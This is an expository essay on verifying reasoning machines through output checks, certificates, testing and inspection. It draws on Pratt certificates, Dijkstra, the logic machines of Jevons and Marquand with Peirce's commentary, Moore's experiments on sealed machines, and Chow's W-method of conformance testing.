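# Whether a reasoning machine can be verified without inspecting its internal workings

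## What it means to verify a machine that reasons

A reasoning machine is any device or program that takes in premises or a problem and produces a conclusion. Examples include pocket calculators, programs that search for proofs, and language models that answer legal questions. Verifying such a machine means gaining good grounds for relying on its conclusions. People have tried to do this by checking its results, testing it on sample problems, and studying how it works inside. The American logician Charles Peirce held that a logic machine gives no assurance of its own correctness and that its users must supply the criticism. Whether they need to inspect its internal workings to do so depends on what they mean by "verified", because the word has several meanings that require different evidence.

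Suppose a machine accepts any whole number greater than 1. If the number is composite (the product of two smaller whole numbers), the machine prints two such factors. Otherwise the number is prime, and the machine prints "prime". For example, it prints 7 × 13 for 91 and "prime" for 97.

If a machine gives 7 and 13 as the factors of 91, a doubter can check the answer with one multiplication. The check works whether the machine found the factors by a clever method, by luck or through a fault in its wiring. The same is true of much larger numbers. *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* (Pratt, 1975) describes how Frank Cole showed a 1903 meeting of the American Mathematical Society that 2^67 − 1 is composite. He wrote out the multiplication of 193707721 by 761838257287 and did not need to say a word. Finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays", but the audience could follow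 the check in a few minutes.

When a machine answers only that a number is prime, a doubter has no factors to multiply as a check. One alternative is to redo the work. Dividing 97 by 2, 3, 5 and 7 leaves remainders of 1, 1, 2 and 6, which proves that 97 is prime, because every composite number below 100 is divisible by at least one of those four. But for a prime as long as Cole's number, which has 21 digits, this method takes hundreds of millions of divisions, and a user who can do them all has little need of the machine.

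Another way to check the answer is to ask the machine for extra output, which computer scientists call a certificate. To show that 97 is prime, the machine could supply the number 5 and the prime factors of 96, which are five 2s and a 3. Using Pratt's method, the user then works out the remainders when three powers of 5 are divided by 97. The remainder is 1 for 5^96, 96 for 5^48, and 35 for 5^32. These results show that the powers of 5 run through 96 different remainders before they repeat, which could not happen if 97 were composite. A user who can neither redo the work nor get a certificate has to trust the machine, and needs evidence about the machine because no more is available about 97.

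### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who calls the machine reliable may mean that its answer for the input 97 is right, that it is right on every permitted input, or that it reaches its answers by a sound method.

The claim about every permitted input has no definite meaning until someone writes a specification, an exact statement of which inputs are permitted and which output is correct for each. Angius, Primiero and Turner (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, explain that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over the thing built, so where the two disagree, the builder must change the program. They add that this is an idealisation, because a specification can fail to capture what people wanted. Suppose a specification defines a prime as a number with no divisor strictly between 1 and itself, but its writers forget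 to exclude the number 1. A machine that prints "prime" for 1 then meets its specification, even though 1 is not prime under the standard definition.

The claim about method depends on the idea of a valid inference, one whose conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. A valid inference can still reach a false conclusion if a premise is false. *Logical Consequence* (Beall, Restall and Sagi, 2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes validity as the absence of a counterexample. One kind of counterexample is an argument of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion. A method is sound if the rules it follows never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, on any input.

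A second machine shows how different these claims are. It prints only "prime" or "composite". Given a number *n*, it raises 3 to the power *n* − 1, divides the result by *n*, and prints "prime" if the remainder is 1. By a theorem of Fermat's, every prime except 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so the machine correctly prints "prime" for 97. It also prints "prime" for some composite numbers, which leave the same remainder. *Pseudoprimes to base 3*, in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists these numbers, beginning with 91.

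This machine is right about 97 and wrong about 91, and its method is unsound. The four divisions that confirmed its answer for 97 don't reveal the flaw, and no further work on 97 could. The faulty step is "this number leaves the remainder 1, therefore it is prime". Since 97 is necessarily prime, looking at 97 alone can never turn up a case where the premise is true and the conclusion is false. One has to judge the rule over all the numbers it applies to, including 91, which is a counterexample.

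Narrowing the permitted inputs to the numbers from 4 to 90 makes the second machine right on every one of them, although its workings are unchanged and its method is still unsound. A critic could repair the inference by adding "and the number lies between 4 and 90" to the premises, but only after checking the cases. If somebody later widens the range to 100, the machine is wrong again. A perfect record over the permitted inputs therefore doesn't prove that the method is sound, which matters once someone uses the machine slightly outside its old range.

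McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) point out in *Certifying Algorithms* that a correct proof that an algorithm works is far from a guarantee that a given program carries it out properly, and that numerous correct algorithms have had incorrect implementations. Someone who has studied only the method on paper therefore knows what the machine should do, but not whether it does it.

### Checking, testing and inspecting

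An output check decides whether one particular output is right, whatever produced it. Multiplying 7 by 13 to confirm that they are factors of 91 is an output check. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of checking that *a* − *b* = *c* by adding *b* to *c* and seeing whether the result is *a*. The check has to cover the whole specification. A sorting program, for example, must return the numbers it received, in ascending order. One pass through the list can confirm the order, but a program that returned only zeros would also pass that check. Without extra output from the program, checking that the numbers are the same is about as hard as sorting them.

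Checking one output gives no assurance about the next, so a user who has checked a thousand factorisations must still check the one after. This is a limited weakness, because a user who checks every answer before relying on it does not need to know whether the machine would have been right on inputs that never came up. The same article calls this kind of assurance "selfish", since it covers only the runs that occur.

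Testing means running a machine on sample inputs to judge how it will do on others. Each test includes an output check, but the sample may not support a conclusion about untried inputs. Between 4 and 1000, the second machine errs on only six numbers: 91, 121, 286, 671, 703 and 949. A tester who draws a hundred different numbers at random from that range has a slightly better than even chance of missing all six and recording a perfect score. A single failure, however, is enough to show that the machine is faulty. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the general point that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

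That is slightly too strong. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* observes that a tester who tries every member of a finite set of inputs has proved the program correct on that set. For the range from 4 to 90, eighty-seven trials are enough. But finite sets are often too large to test in full. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, describes a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would need.

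Dijkstra's multiplier is a black box as long as people observe only its inputs and outputs. He concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate that a black box is correct, and that the only hope is to take its structure into account. This is inspection, which means examining a machine's design, program or internal states to learn how it will behave. His argument is strong, but it applies to the claim that the multiplier is correct for every permitted input. Anyone can check a single product with pencil and paper, without examining the circuit.

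Inspecting the second machine takes a minute. A mathematician who reads its rule sees that the machine infers primes from remainders, while Fermat's theorem goes from primes to remainders, so she needs no test runs to know that the method lacks a justification. Large programs are harder to verify by inspection. Dijkstra noted that if each of *N* components has a probability *p* of being correct, the whole program has a probability of roughly *p*^*N*. With a hundred components at 99 per cent each, that is about 37 per cent. Formal verification, in which people prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, can remove the doubt but takes considerable work. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* reports a case in which the proof for a 1,000-line compiler optimisation ran to 10,000 lines and took more than a person-year. McConnell and colleagues add that, strictly speaking,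 such a proof also requires proofs about the processor, operating system and compiler beneath the program.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

A machine can fail by printing something false or by printing nothing. Logicians distinguish these failures by calling a system sound if every conclusion it produces is true, and complete if it produces every true conclusion of the kind it was built to produce. Pratt had to prove both properties for his system for certifying primes, and the two proofs are quite different. He proved soundness by showing that no composite number can have a certificate, and completeness by showing that every prime has one. *Pratt Certificate*, an entry in an archive of computer-checked mathematics, contains formal versions of both results.

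Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve without the other. A machine that never prints anything is sound, because it makes no false claims. One that prints "prime" for every number is complete, because it misses no primes, but it is wrong about composites such as 91. A machine that recognises every prime except 3 but also accepts some composites is nearly complete, though still unsound.

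When the machine prints nothing, the user knows that an answer is missing and can look elsewhere, but a false answer of "prime" looks exactly like a true one. Checking each output catches false answers, but it doesn't help when there is no output. Anyone who needs to know beforehand that the machine will always answer has to test or inspect it.

"Sound" also has a narrower meaning for single arguments, which are sound if they are valid and their premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of an argument that is invalid, and so unsound, even though its premises and conclusion are all true. The second machine's correct answer for 97 is the same situation.

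### Deductions, predictions and diagnoses

Arithmetic is a favourable case for verification because whether 91 is composite depends only on the number and the rules of multiplication. Many machines draw conclusions that their premises support but do not guarantee. Beall and colleagues give the example of a swan called Smoothy. Every swan seen so far has been white, so someone concludes that Smoothy must be white too. Smoothy may still be black, and checking the argument again will not settle the question, because that requires looking at the bird.

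Users usually cannot check a machine's diagnosis or forecast before they must decide whether to act on it. If a machine reads a patient's test results and prints "pneumonia", a doctor can confirm that it read the figures correctly, but the same figures may fit another illness. To find out which one the patient has, she needs new facts, such as a further scan or the course of the disease. A weather forecast can be checked only after the period it covers, and even then one outcome is poor evidence about the method, since a dry day will follow three in ten of the best possible forecasts of a 70 per cent chance of rain. When deciding, the user must therefore rely on the machine's past record, which helps only if the new case resembles the old ones, or on inspection of its internal workings.

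Deductive checks are limited too, because they test only whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Suppose a machine is given the premises "if we charge high fees, only the rich will enrol" and "we charge high fees". It could conclude that only the rich will enrol, and a checker could confirm that step, even if the first premise were false.

Verification of a reasoning machine can be judged by what the user can be sure of afterwards, what supports that assurance, and what the user must still take on trust. If a machine says that 91 is composite and gives the factors 7 and 13, the user can confirm the answer with one multiplication, trusting only their own arithmetic. If it says only that 97 is prime, the user must take nearly everything on trust, including the method, the program that carries it out, and the hardware it runs on.

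## Marquand's logic machine and Peirce's demand for criticism

Allan Marquand built a machine for drawing logical conclusions during the academic year 1881–82, soon after he went to Princeton to teach Latin and logic. He had written his doctoral thesis under Charles Peirce at Johns Hopkins University, according to the website History-Computer. In *Logical Machines* (1887), Peirce compared the device with an older one by the English economist and logician Stanley Jevons. He returned to such machines in two later texts, which on a first reading contradict each other on whether a user has to examine the machine. In *Minute Logic* (1902), he treated a machine's wheels as irrelevant to logical criticism, but in an undated manuscript, *Reasoning and Instinct*, he wrote that only our examination of a fixed machine can assure us that its conclusions are correct.

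### Sixteen combinations

Both machines represent each class of things by a letter. A capital means that a thing belongs to the class and a small letter means that it does not, so ABcd stands for things that are A and B but neither C nor D. Four letters give 16 combinations, and everything falls under exactly one of them. A premise such as "All D is C" rules out every combination that contains both D and c. The operator enters the premises, and the machine removes the combinations they rule out, leaving the kinds of thing that may still exist.

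Jevons had first done this by hand. On his logical slate, the user crossed off the combinations that the premises ruled out. On his logical abacus, the user lifted a wooden slip for each surviving combination to a higher ledge with a ruler. Both methods required great care. In the machine that Jevons built in 1869 and showed to the Royal Society a year later, the operator only pressed keys, and levers did the lifting. *Logical Machines* (Amini, 2008), which has the same title as Peirce's article, cites a description of the machine as a very small upright piano.

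Peirce gave the example of entering "All D is C" and "All C is B". The first premise removes the four combinations that contain D and c, the second removes the four that contain C and b, and eight are left.

| | CD | Cd | cD | cd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AB** | remains | remains | out: D without C | remains |
| **Ab** | out: C without B | out: C without B | out: D without C | remains |
| **aB** | remains | remains | out: D without C | remains |
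| **ab** | out: C without B | out: C without B | out: D without C | remains |

Only two of the remaining combinations, ABCD and aBCD, contain D. Both contain B, so all D is B. Peirce remarked that finding this in the columns of Jevons's machine seemed much harder than drawing the conclusion without any machine.

Marquand's machine was easier to use than Jevons's. Jevons's operator had to enter each premise as an equation, so that "All D is C" became D = CD, and needed separate letter keys for each side. Including the keys for "or", "equals" and the full stops, there were 21. Marquand's machine had eight letter keys and two more for operations such as erasing. Keys pressed together meant "or", and keys pressed one after another meant "and". To enter "All A is B", the operator pressed the keys for a (not A) and B together, since a thing must either not be A or be B, and then pulled a cord to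 make the entry take effect. Peirce counted two presses of the keys for a simple syllogism, against ten movements on Jevons's machine. Marquand also arranged the combinations in two dimensions, much as in the table above, so that the operator could read the result at a glance.

Peirce recalled seeing Marquand's machine set up with three premises about a company's board: the board consists of bondholders and shareholders, no member is both, and all the bondholders are members. Three letters, standing for member, bondholder and shareholder, give eight combinations. The first premise removes members who are neither bondholders nor shareholders, the second removes members who are both, and the third removes the two kinds of bondholder who are not on the board. The four remaining combinations are members who hold only bonds, members who hold only shares, non-members who hold only shares, and non-members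 who hold neither. None of these includes both bonds and shares, so no shareholder is a bondholder.

Anyone can judge this method without seeing either machine. It removes a combination only when a premise rules out things of that kind. If the premises are true, everything that exists therefore falls under one of the remaining combinations, and if every remaining combination with D also has B, every D must be B. The method also cannot miss a conclusion of this sort. If a combination with D but without B remained, a world containing a single thing of that kind would make the premises true and "All D is B" false, so the conclusion would not follow. This argument covers everything that an operator could enter. There are 65,536 ways for the sixteen combinations to stay or go, and trying them all at one a minute would take about forty-five days without a break.

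An actual machine can still have a bad lever, and the harm depends on how the lever fails. Suppose that in Peirce's example AbCD stays on display when it should disappear. The operator sees a D without B and misses the valid conclusion that all D is B. Suppose instead that ABCD disappears although no premise excludes it. The only D left is then aBCD, and the operator concludes that no D is A, which does not follow. The user can catch either fault by comparing each of the sixteen combinations with the two premises. This takes a minute or two and requires no knowledge of the levers, but it becomes tedious with more letters, since six give 64 combinations and ten give 1,024.

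### What the operator still had to do

The English philosopher F. H. Bradley denied that such a machine reaches conclusions. In a passage that Amini quotes from *The Principles of Logic*, Bradley says the process has not finished when the machinery stops, and that reading the conclusion "is to some extent making it".

Peirce had already conceded these facts in 1887, when he wrote that neither machine really gives the conclusion of two syllogistic premises and that both leave the user to pick it out from a list of possible kinds. When the operator enters "All A is B" and "All B is C" on Marquand's machine, it shows eight combinations instead of the wanted answer, "All A is C". The operator has to pick out the two that contain A, which are ABCD and ABCd, and then see that B and D do not matter. In his later recollection of the board of bondholders, Peirce wrote as though the finished conclusion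 had appeared on the machine's face, but he had warned his readers not to expect accuracy in the details.

The operator also has to decide which conclusion to look for. In the worked example, the machine removes eight combinations, and excluding any one or more of them gives a conclusion that follows from the premises, such as that nothing is AbCD. There are 255 such conclusions, including "All D is B".

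Bradley drew a broader conclusion, that the machine performs mechanically an operation which would be an inference if someone performed it "ideally". As far as Amini can tell, "ideally" here means "in the mind", so Bradley has assumed what he set out to show. This criticism seems fair, but the practical half of Bradley's objection still holds. Someone who relies on "All D is B" relies on the levers for the eight combinations and on his own eye for the rest, and even a perfect machine would not prevent him from misreading the columns. How much the reader must do depends on the design. Peirce proposed a machine with six letters and several additional faces, the first of which would ignore the letter F, the next F and E, and so on, so that the machine itself would drop the irrelevant letters.

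A harder problem in *Reasoning and Instinct* shows how an answer can go wrong after the reasoning is over. A scientific society has three sections, A, B and C. Members who belong to A but not B, to B but not C, or to C but not A may read a paper only if they have paid their subscription. Members who belong to A but not C, or to B or C but not A, may exhibit an experiment only if they have paid. Every member must do one or the other. The problem is to find the least addition to the rules that would compel everyone to pay. It requires six letters, too many for the machines of the day, but Peirce took the answer a larger machine would give from an article by the logician Christine Ladd-Franklin. The answer is that no member of all three sections may read a paper without having paid, and no member of Section A or Section C may exhibit an experiment without reading a paper.

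This addition, as Peirce worded it, would make everyone pay, but it is not the least addition that would. Someone who belongs only to Section A must already pay, whether he reads or exhibits. The new rule would also stop him from exhibiting an experiment after he had paid, unless he read a paper as well, and this would not bring in any more subscriptions. It is enough to close the only two gaps in the old rules: an unpaid member of all three sections may read, and an unpaid member of both A and C may exhibit. Peirce may have copied the solution carelessly. A reader can find the mistake by comparing the answer with the question, without knowing who or what produced it. But a reader who forgot the word "least" and checked only that everyone would have to pay would accept the answer as correct.

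### Parts that stand in the same relation

Peirce thought that the secret of all reasoning machines was very simple. The builder must be able to set up the same general relation between parts of the machine that the reasoning depends on. To get from "if A then B" and "if B then C" to "if A then C", he links the parts so that whenever event A occurs in the machine, event B must occur too, and he links B to C in the same way. A then cannot occur without C, although nobody connected the two directly. Algebra rests on the same principle, except that people set its rules by convention, whereas a machine depends directly on the laws of nature. Peirce held that every machine reasons in this sense, because the relations between its parts bring about further relations that nobody intended. He even counted a chemist's distilling vessels as logical machines.

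A builder can therefore fail in two ways. He may choose a relation between the parts that does not match the relation between the things reasoned about, or the parts may not maintain the relation he chose, as when a worn link lets A happen without B. The laws of nature do not prevent such failures, because a machine with a worn link obeys those laws as strictly as a new one.

Peirce also found two "inherent impotencies" in every machine. First, it lacks initiative, since it cannot find its own problems or choose between procedures. He mentioned a simple proposition about ten straight lines in a plane, which the German geometer von Staudt proved from a few premises in 70 or 80 steps, and asked how anyone could make a machine that would find its way through such a proof. He did not consider this lack of initiative a defect, because we want a machine to do our business and not its own, and he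 gave the balloon as an example of a machine with too much initiative. Second, a machine has a fixed capacity. One built for four letters cannot handle a fifth, but a mind working with a pencil and plenty of paper has no such limit.

Amini thinks both diagnoses fail. The English mathematician Charles Babbage had already conceived a machine, the analytical engine, that could carry out different procedures according to its instructions, and Amini finds Peirce rather insensitive to this fact. He argues that the limit on capacity is only a limit on external memory. Peirce gave the mind unlimited paper and the machine none, but a machine with unlimited storage would be in the same position as a mind with pencil and paper. This argument is convincing about capacity. Amini is more careful about originality, because he also rejects Alan Turing's argument that a universal machine, one that can imitate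 any other, must be original if any machine is, which in his view leaves open whether any machine is original.

Amini is more sympathetic to Peirce's doubts about the logic of relations, which covers statements such as "everyone admires somebody", where a word links two things rather than only sorting them into classes. In 1883 Peirce wrote that the algebra of this logic could not follow "hard and fast rules". Amini sees this as a premonition of Alonzo Church's 1936 proof that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement in such a logic, whether it is a theorem. He admits that the remark is ambiguous and that Peirce tried to give clear rules two years later. By 1887 Peirce saw no great difficulty in building a machine for relations, though he expected its operator to have as much to do as a weaver at a hand loom with many shuttles. Church's theorem limits which questions a machine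 can settle, but it gives no reason to distrust a proof that the machine does produce, since a reader can still check it line by line.

All these criticisms concern how much a machine can do. Even a machine with ample memory and instructions for any procedure could still print false conclusions.

### Criticism that ignores the wheels

In *Preliminary Sketch of Logic* (1869), long before Marquand's machine, Peirce compared logic to a bank-note detector, a guide that describes each kind of note so that people can test the ones they receive. The guide doesn't need to explain how the notes are made. Peirce began *Minute Logic*, a book he never published, by calling logic the theory of the conditions that make reasonings secure. According to Hookway's *Normative Logic and Psychology*, the first chapter reviews thirteen methods that logicians have used, including the appeal to psychology. Peirce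 rejected that appeal and used logic machines to argue against it.

Peirce took the machines of Jevons, Marquand and Babbage to perform inferences. "If from true premisses they always yield true conclusions, what more could be desired?" he asked in the *Collected Papers*, as quoted by Amini. He added that the machines have no souls that we know of and do not appear to think, and that even if we found that they did think, it would have no bearing on whether their operations are logically correct.

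Peirce expected opponents to reply that such a machine infers nothing and that we do the inferring. On their view, we know how the machine was built, either in detail or in general terms from testimony, and infer from this that the number it displays must stand in a certain arithmetical relation to the numbers we put in. They would add that if calculating machines reason, other things reason far better. Yacht designers drag solid shapes through water and learn facts of hydrodynamics that defeated generations of mathematicians, so blocks of wood would be better reasoners than the brains of Gauss and Stokes. A steam engine would solve a problem in thermodynamics at every revolution, and a match would solve one when struck.

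Peirce replied that all of this is "absolutely just". He held that a logical machine reasons no more than any other machine does, and differs only in applying a very simple principle in a complicated way, while the others apply an obscure principle in a monotonous way. He argued that a man can also be regarded as a machine, one that receives a written statement of fact and produces a written conclusion. Since a machine could do the same, the performance has no essential connection with the fact that the machine works by geared wheels and the man by "an ill-understood arrangement of brain-cells", and even less with the fact that the man thinks. Peirce allowed that thinking may have everything to do with the life of reasoning, but he held that it has nothing to do with logical criticism. Such criticism concerns only whether a true premise could go with a false conclusion, or some variant of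 that question, and it applies equally to the man's performance and the machine's.

Peirce conceded the objection so readily that he passed over its most useful part. His imagined opponents describe rather well how someone uses a calculating machine. The user sets the numbers, reads the result, and infers that it is their product because she knows how the machine works or because someone has told her. Most users have only been told, so their confidence depends on someone else's inspection, and logical criticism of one result neither strengthens nor weakens that confidence.

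Peirce wrote that if there were any doubt that people can reason badly, it might be worth examining the process and mechanism of their thinking, but that there is no doubt that they often do. Whether a particular machine can go wrong may be a real question, especially when its maker claims that it cannot. By Peirce's reasoning, it might then be worth examining the mechanism, though he was writing about people and did not draw that conclusion himself. Later in the same chapter of *Minute Logic*, he relaxed his ban on observations of how we think when he came to the theory of method, the branch of logic that deals with how to conduct an inquiry. He thought the ban had served its purpose by then and should not hamper a practical subject.

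Peirce argued against the psychologists that the existence of logical machines shows logic does not depend on any process of thought. Amini finds this argument novel but thinks the machines' existence settles nothing by itself about the nature of logic, because others have drawn from it the contradictory conclusion that logic consists only of mechanical operations. This objection weakens Peirce's case against the psychologists more than his account of criticism, because a person doesn't need a theory of what logic is to ask whether "All D is B" can be false while "All D is C" and "All C is B" are true.

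### Assurance from our own examination

Peirce did not date *Reasoning and Instinct*, but he must have written it around the same time as *Minute Logic*. He wrote that people had built several logical machines "some fifteen or twenty years ago", which suggests a date between 1897 and 1902 if we count from Marquand's machine. His example of a mortal man is "Aquinaldo", presumably Emilio Aguinaldo, who led the Filipino war against the United States from 1899 to 1901. So a change of mind over the decades does not explain the difference between the two texts.

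In the manuscript, Peirce imagined a machine far beyond Marquand's that would produce all the known theorems of arithmetic and advance the subject faster than mathematicians were. He thought building it was only a question of expense. He would not deny that it was a reasoning machine merely because it was not conscious or reached its results by different means than we do. He wrote that words such as "reasoning" are instruments, and that only their usefulness should determine how we apply them.

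He considers the word useful because it separates opinions that people form self-critically from those they form by rote. His example of the latter is a person who applies a rule of arithmetic without having learned the reason for it. A pupil may know that to multiply by ten one writes a zero at the end. This works for 25 but fails for 2.5, and the pupil cannot tell this from the rule alone. Such a person follows a fixed method with no assurance that it is correct, and if it does not fit the case, "we go hopelessly astray". In genuine reasoning we approve our method deliberately, but we stand ready to re-examine and improve it, and to criticise our criticism of it.

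Peirce then applied this to machines that work by a fixed principle belonging to their plan and would not improve themselves if they had a defect. Such a machine may be a useful aid in reasoning, and may even work out every possible conclusion correctly, but "the machine itself would afford no assurance that its conclusions would be correct". That assurance could come only from our critical examination of the machine, so it is not, strictly speaking, a reasoning machine.

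This distinction does not separate people from machines. The pupil with his nought belongs in the same class as the machine with its crank and levers, and Peirce found traces of self-criticism in animals. His example was the palm-swifts of Jamaica, which lost one of their favourite trees in a storm in 1857, gave up living in palms, and took over the swallows' nests in a public building. He expected to find every grade of control in nature, from blindness almost to the highest rationality.

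### Whether the two texts agree

Peirce did not use the word "reasoning" consistently. In 1887 he called every machine a reasoning machine. In *Minute Logic* he said the machines of Jevons and Marquand perform inferences, but in *Reasoning and Instinct* he said a machine with a fixed method does not strictly reason at all. This matters little, since he held that usefulness should decide how broadly such a word applies. The more serious difficulty is that in *Minute Logic* he asked what more anyone could want than a machine that always goes from truth to truth, while in *Reasoning and Instinct* he described such a machine and found something missing.

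The "if" in Peirce's question eases the difficulty. He wants nothing more from the machines if they always yield true conclusions from true premises, but in *Reasoning and Instinct* he asks how anyone would know that they do. A machine can be right every time even if its users have no grounds for thinking so. The earlier section's prime-testing machine was right on every number from 4 to 90, but a user who had neither tried them all nor studied its rule could not have known that.

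Peirce had the means to connect the two points in his 1880 paper "On the Algebra of Logic". He held that an inference follows a general habit, which can be stated as a rule that whenever a premise of a certain kind is true, a conclusion that stands in a certain relation to it is also true. He called this rule the leading principle, and the inference is valid if the principle holds. In the worked example, the principle is that for any three classes, if all of the first belongs to the second and all of the second belongs to the third, then all of the first belongs to the third. The validity of even a single inference therefore involves a claim about every case of the same form.

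A broken machine might display "All D is B" whatever the operator enters. If the operator enters Peirce's premises, that answer is correct. A critic who compares the answer with the premises will rightly pass it, because she can supply a true leading principle that connects them. But the machine was working on another principle, on which any premises yield "All D is B", so it will mislead a user whose premises don't support that conclusion. The critic has checked only one answer, and she cannot infer from it which principle the machine works on, because many principles would have produced it.

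On this reading, the wheels play no part in making an inference valid, which is Peirce's point in *Minute Logic*, but they can still be evidence of the principle on which a machine works. Peirce never compared the two passages, so this way of reconciling them is an interpretation, though it fits his words in both. A user who wants to rely on a machine's conclusions without checking each one needs a general justification for trusting them, and a machine with a fixed method does not provide its own.

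Peirce's wording gives mixed evidence about what the critic must examine to get that warrant. In "our critical examination of it", "it" refers to the machine, which suggests wheels and levers. But the fault he had just been discussing was a fixed *method* whose correctness nobody has examined, and his machine works by a "fixed principle involved in the plan of it", which suggests that the critic should study the rule. The pupil's trouble with 2.5 lies in his rule, and a critic could find it without studying his brain-cells.

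In Marquand's case, the argument about removing combinations shows that the rule is sound, while a mechanic can establish that each lever, such as the one for AbCD, moves as the drawings require. Neither result establishes the other, so assurance about the actual machine requires both examinations, or the first plus a check of the outputs. Later disputes over computer proofs were partly about this difference between having a sound method and executing it correctly. Peirce's wording leaves unclear which examination he meant, and it also allows a more modest one, in which the critic tries the machine on problems with known answers. He did not say how much examination would be enough.

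Peirce did say that self-criticism can never be complete, because "the last act of criticism is always itself open to criticism". His own manuscript contains an example. To show how deduction works, he asked the reader to imagine a pentagon ABCDE and draw the diagonals AC and AD, which divide it into three triangles. The angles of each triangle add up to two right angles, so those of the pentagon add up to six. By varying the shape, he wrote, we convince ourselves that the division always works as long as no two sides cross. But if we push corner B inwards past the line AC, triangle ABC falls outside the pentagon, and the three triangles no longer make it up. The total of six right angles is still correct, and drawing the diagonals from B repairs the proof for that shape. Peirce drew variants with corners A and D pushed in, but apparently did not try B. He had deliberately examined his method,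 approved it, and reached a true conclusion by a step that fails in some of the cases he meant it to cover.

A machine that corrected itself would face the same limit. Suppose Marquand had added a second set of levers, a comparison of the two results, and a device that reset any lever that had slipped. This arrangement would catch a slip in one set but not a flaw in the rule that both sets share, and somebody would still have to examine the fixed principle by which the comparing device worked. Peirce allowed that a machine able to improve itself wherever it had a defect might count as a reasoner, but he did not say whether correction by a fixed rule would qualify. He also held that as long as we remain disposed to criticise ourselves and inquire further, we shall eventually reach the truth of any question whose truth can be reached, but this long-run assurance does not help anyone decide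 now whether the machine's last answer was right.

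## A sealed machine known only by its answers

Peirce left open how much a critic could learn about a machine by giving it problems without opening it. The American mathematician Edward Moore answered this for one large class of machines in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956). He imagined an experimenter who chooses the inputs to a sealed device, reads its outputs, and tries to work out from them what kind of machine is inside.

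Moore assumed that the device has a finite number of internal states. A state is whatever the device retains from earlier inputs that can affect its later answers. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked, and a push has a different result in each. Engineers call a device with a finite number of states a finite-state machine. Its current state and next input together determine its answer and its next state.

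Two machines with different internal parts may give the same answers to every possible sequence of inputs. No outside experiment could tell them apart, and a person who wants only correct answers does not need to. But Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would give the same results in that experiment and different results in some other one.

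Suppose the experiment takes 1,000 key presses. A builder can copy the original machine and add a counter, so that the copy behaves exactly like the original for 1,000 presses and gives a wrong answer on the next. The copy needs roughly a thousand times as many states, but still a finite number. Choosing each key based on earlier answers doesn't help the experimenter, because both machines give the same answers throughout the experiment. Lee and Yannakakis point out in *Conformance Testing* that when a black box is tested against a specification, without an upper limit on its number of states, even a very long test may never reach the faulty part of the machine.

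### One wrong answer in 100 million

Imagine a device with ten digit keys and a reset button. After each digit, it shows whether the sum of the digits since the last reset is even or odd. It has a single fault. If the first eight digits after a reset are 27182818, it shows "even" after the eighth, although their sum is 37. Its answers are correct again from the next digit onwards.

There are 100 million sequences of eight digits, so a tester who tries one every second needs more than three years to try them all. If she tries a million different ones at random, she has one chance in a hundred of finding the fault. Her sample could support an estimate of how often the device errs, but not a claim that it never does. Even if she tries all 100 million without seeing an error, she has ruled out only the faults that appear within eight digits of a reset. She would miss a fault that needs nine digits,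 and there are a billion sequences of that length.

Moore's result also shows that testing every input proves a machine correct only if its answers do not depend on earlier inputs. Eighty-seven trials cover every number from 4 to 90 on the earlier prime-testing machine, but a machine with some memory could print "prime" the first time someone enters 89 and "composite" the second time. Likewise, running all 2^54 multiplications would prove Dijkstra's multiplier correct only if the circuit retained nothing from one multiplication to the next.

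### When a finite set of tests is enough

If the tester knows that the sealed machine has at most *m* states, and she can reliably reset it, a finite set of tests can determine whether it meets its specification. According to Lee and Yannakakis, the Soviet researcher M. P. Vasilevskii proved in 1973 how long such tests need to be, but did not give an efficient way to construct them. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) supplied a construction that engineers now call the W-method.

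Suppose the specification is itself a finite-state machine with *n* states, no two of which behave alike. A transition is a move the specification can make from one state on one input. Chow's construction uses two sets of input sequences, *P* and *W*. For each transition, *P* contains a sequence that leads to the transition's starting state, and the same sequence with the transition's input added at the end. For any two states, *W* contains at least one sequence that produces different answers from them. Each test consists of a reset, a sequence from *P*, any sequence of up to *m* − *n* inputs (possibly none), and a sequence from *W*, and the tester runs every such combination.

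A small example is a machine with two keys, 0 and 1, that reports after each key press whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Its specification has two states, Even and Odd. *P* consists of the empty sequence, 0, 1, 10 and 11, which together exercise all four transitions. *W* needs only the sequence 0, because pressing 0 produces "even" in the Even state and "odd" in the Odd state. If the sealed machine has at most two states, the tests need no middle part, and the tester adds a 0 to the end of each member of *P*.

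| Test | Correct answers | What the last answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | In its starting state, the machine answers 0 with "even" |
| 10 | odd, odd | After a 1, it answers 0 with "odd", so it is in a second state |
| 00 | even, even | After a 0, it is still in the starting state |
| 100 | odd, odd, odd | In the second state, a 0 leaves it there |
| 110 | odd, even, even | In the second state, a 1 takes it back to the starting state |

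The first two tests show that the machine has at least two states. If it has at most two, the tester has found them all and can tell which one the machine is in by pressing 0. The other three tests then show where the remaining key presses lead. She has now seen the answer and the next state for both keys in both states, and longer sequences only repeat these steps. Five short tests therefore establish that the machine is right on infinitely many sequences. She can skip 0 and 10, because 00 and 100 begin with them, which leaves eight key presses in total.

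The final 0 in each test is essential. Chow notes that testers commonly try to exercise every transition at least once, which the single sequence 0101 does here. Suppose the machine correctly prints "even" after the second 1 but stays in the Odd state. It still passes 0101. The test 110 exposes the fault, because the machine prints "odd" after the last 0.

Chow wanted to test designs before anyone turned them into programs. He knew the design he was testing, and the unknown machine was the correct design, which had been described to him only in prose. His theorem also holds when the specification is known and the machine is sealed, and *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) presents it this way.

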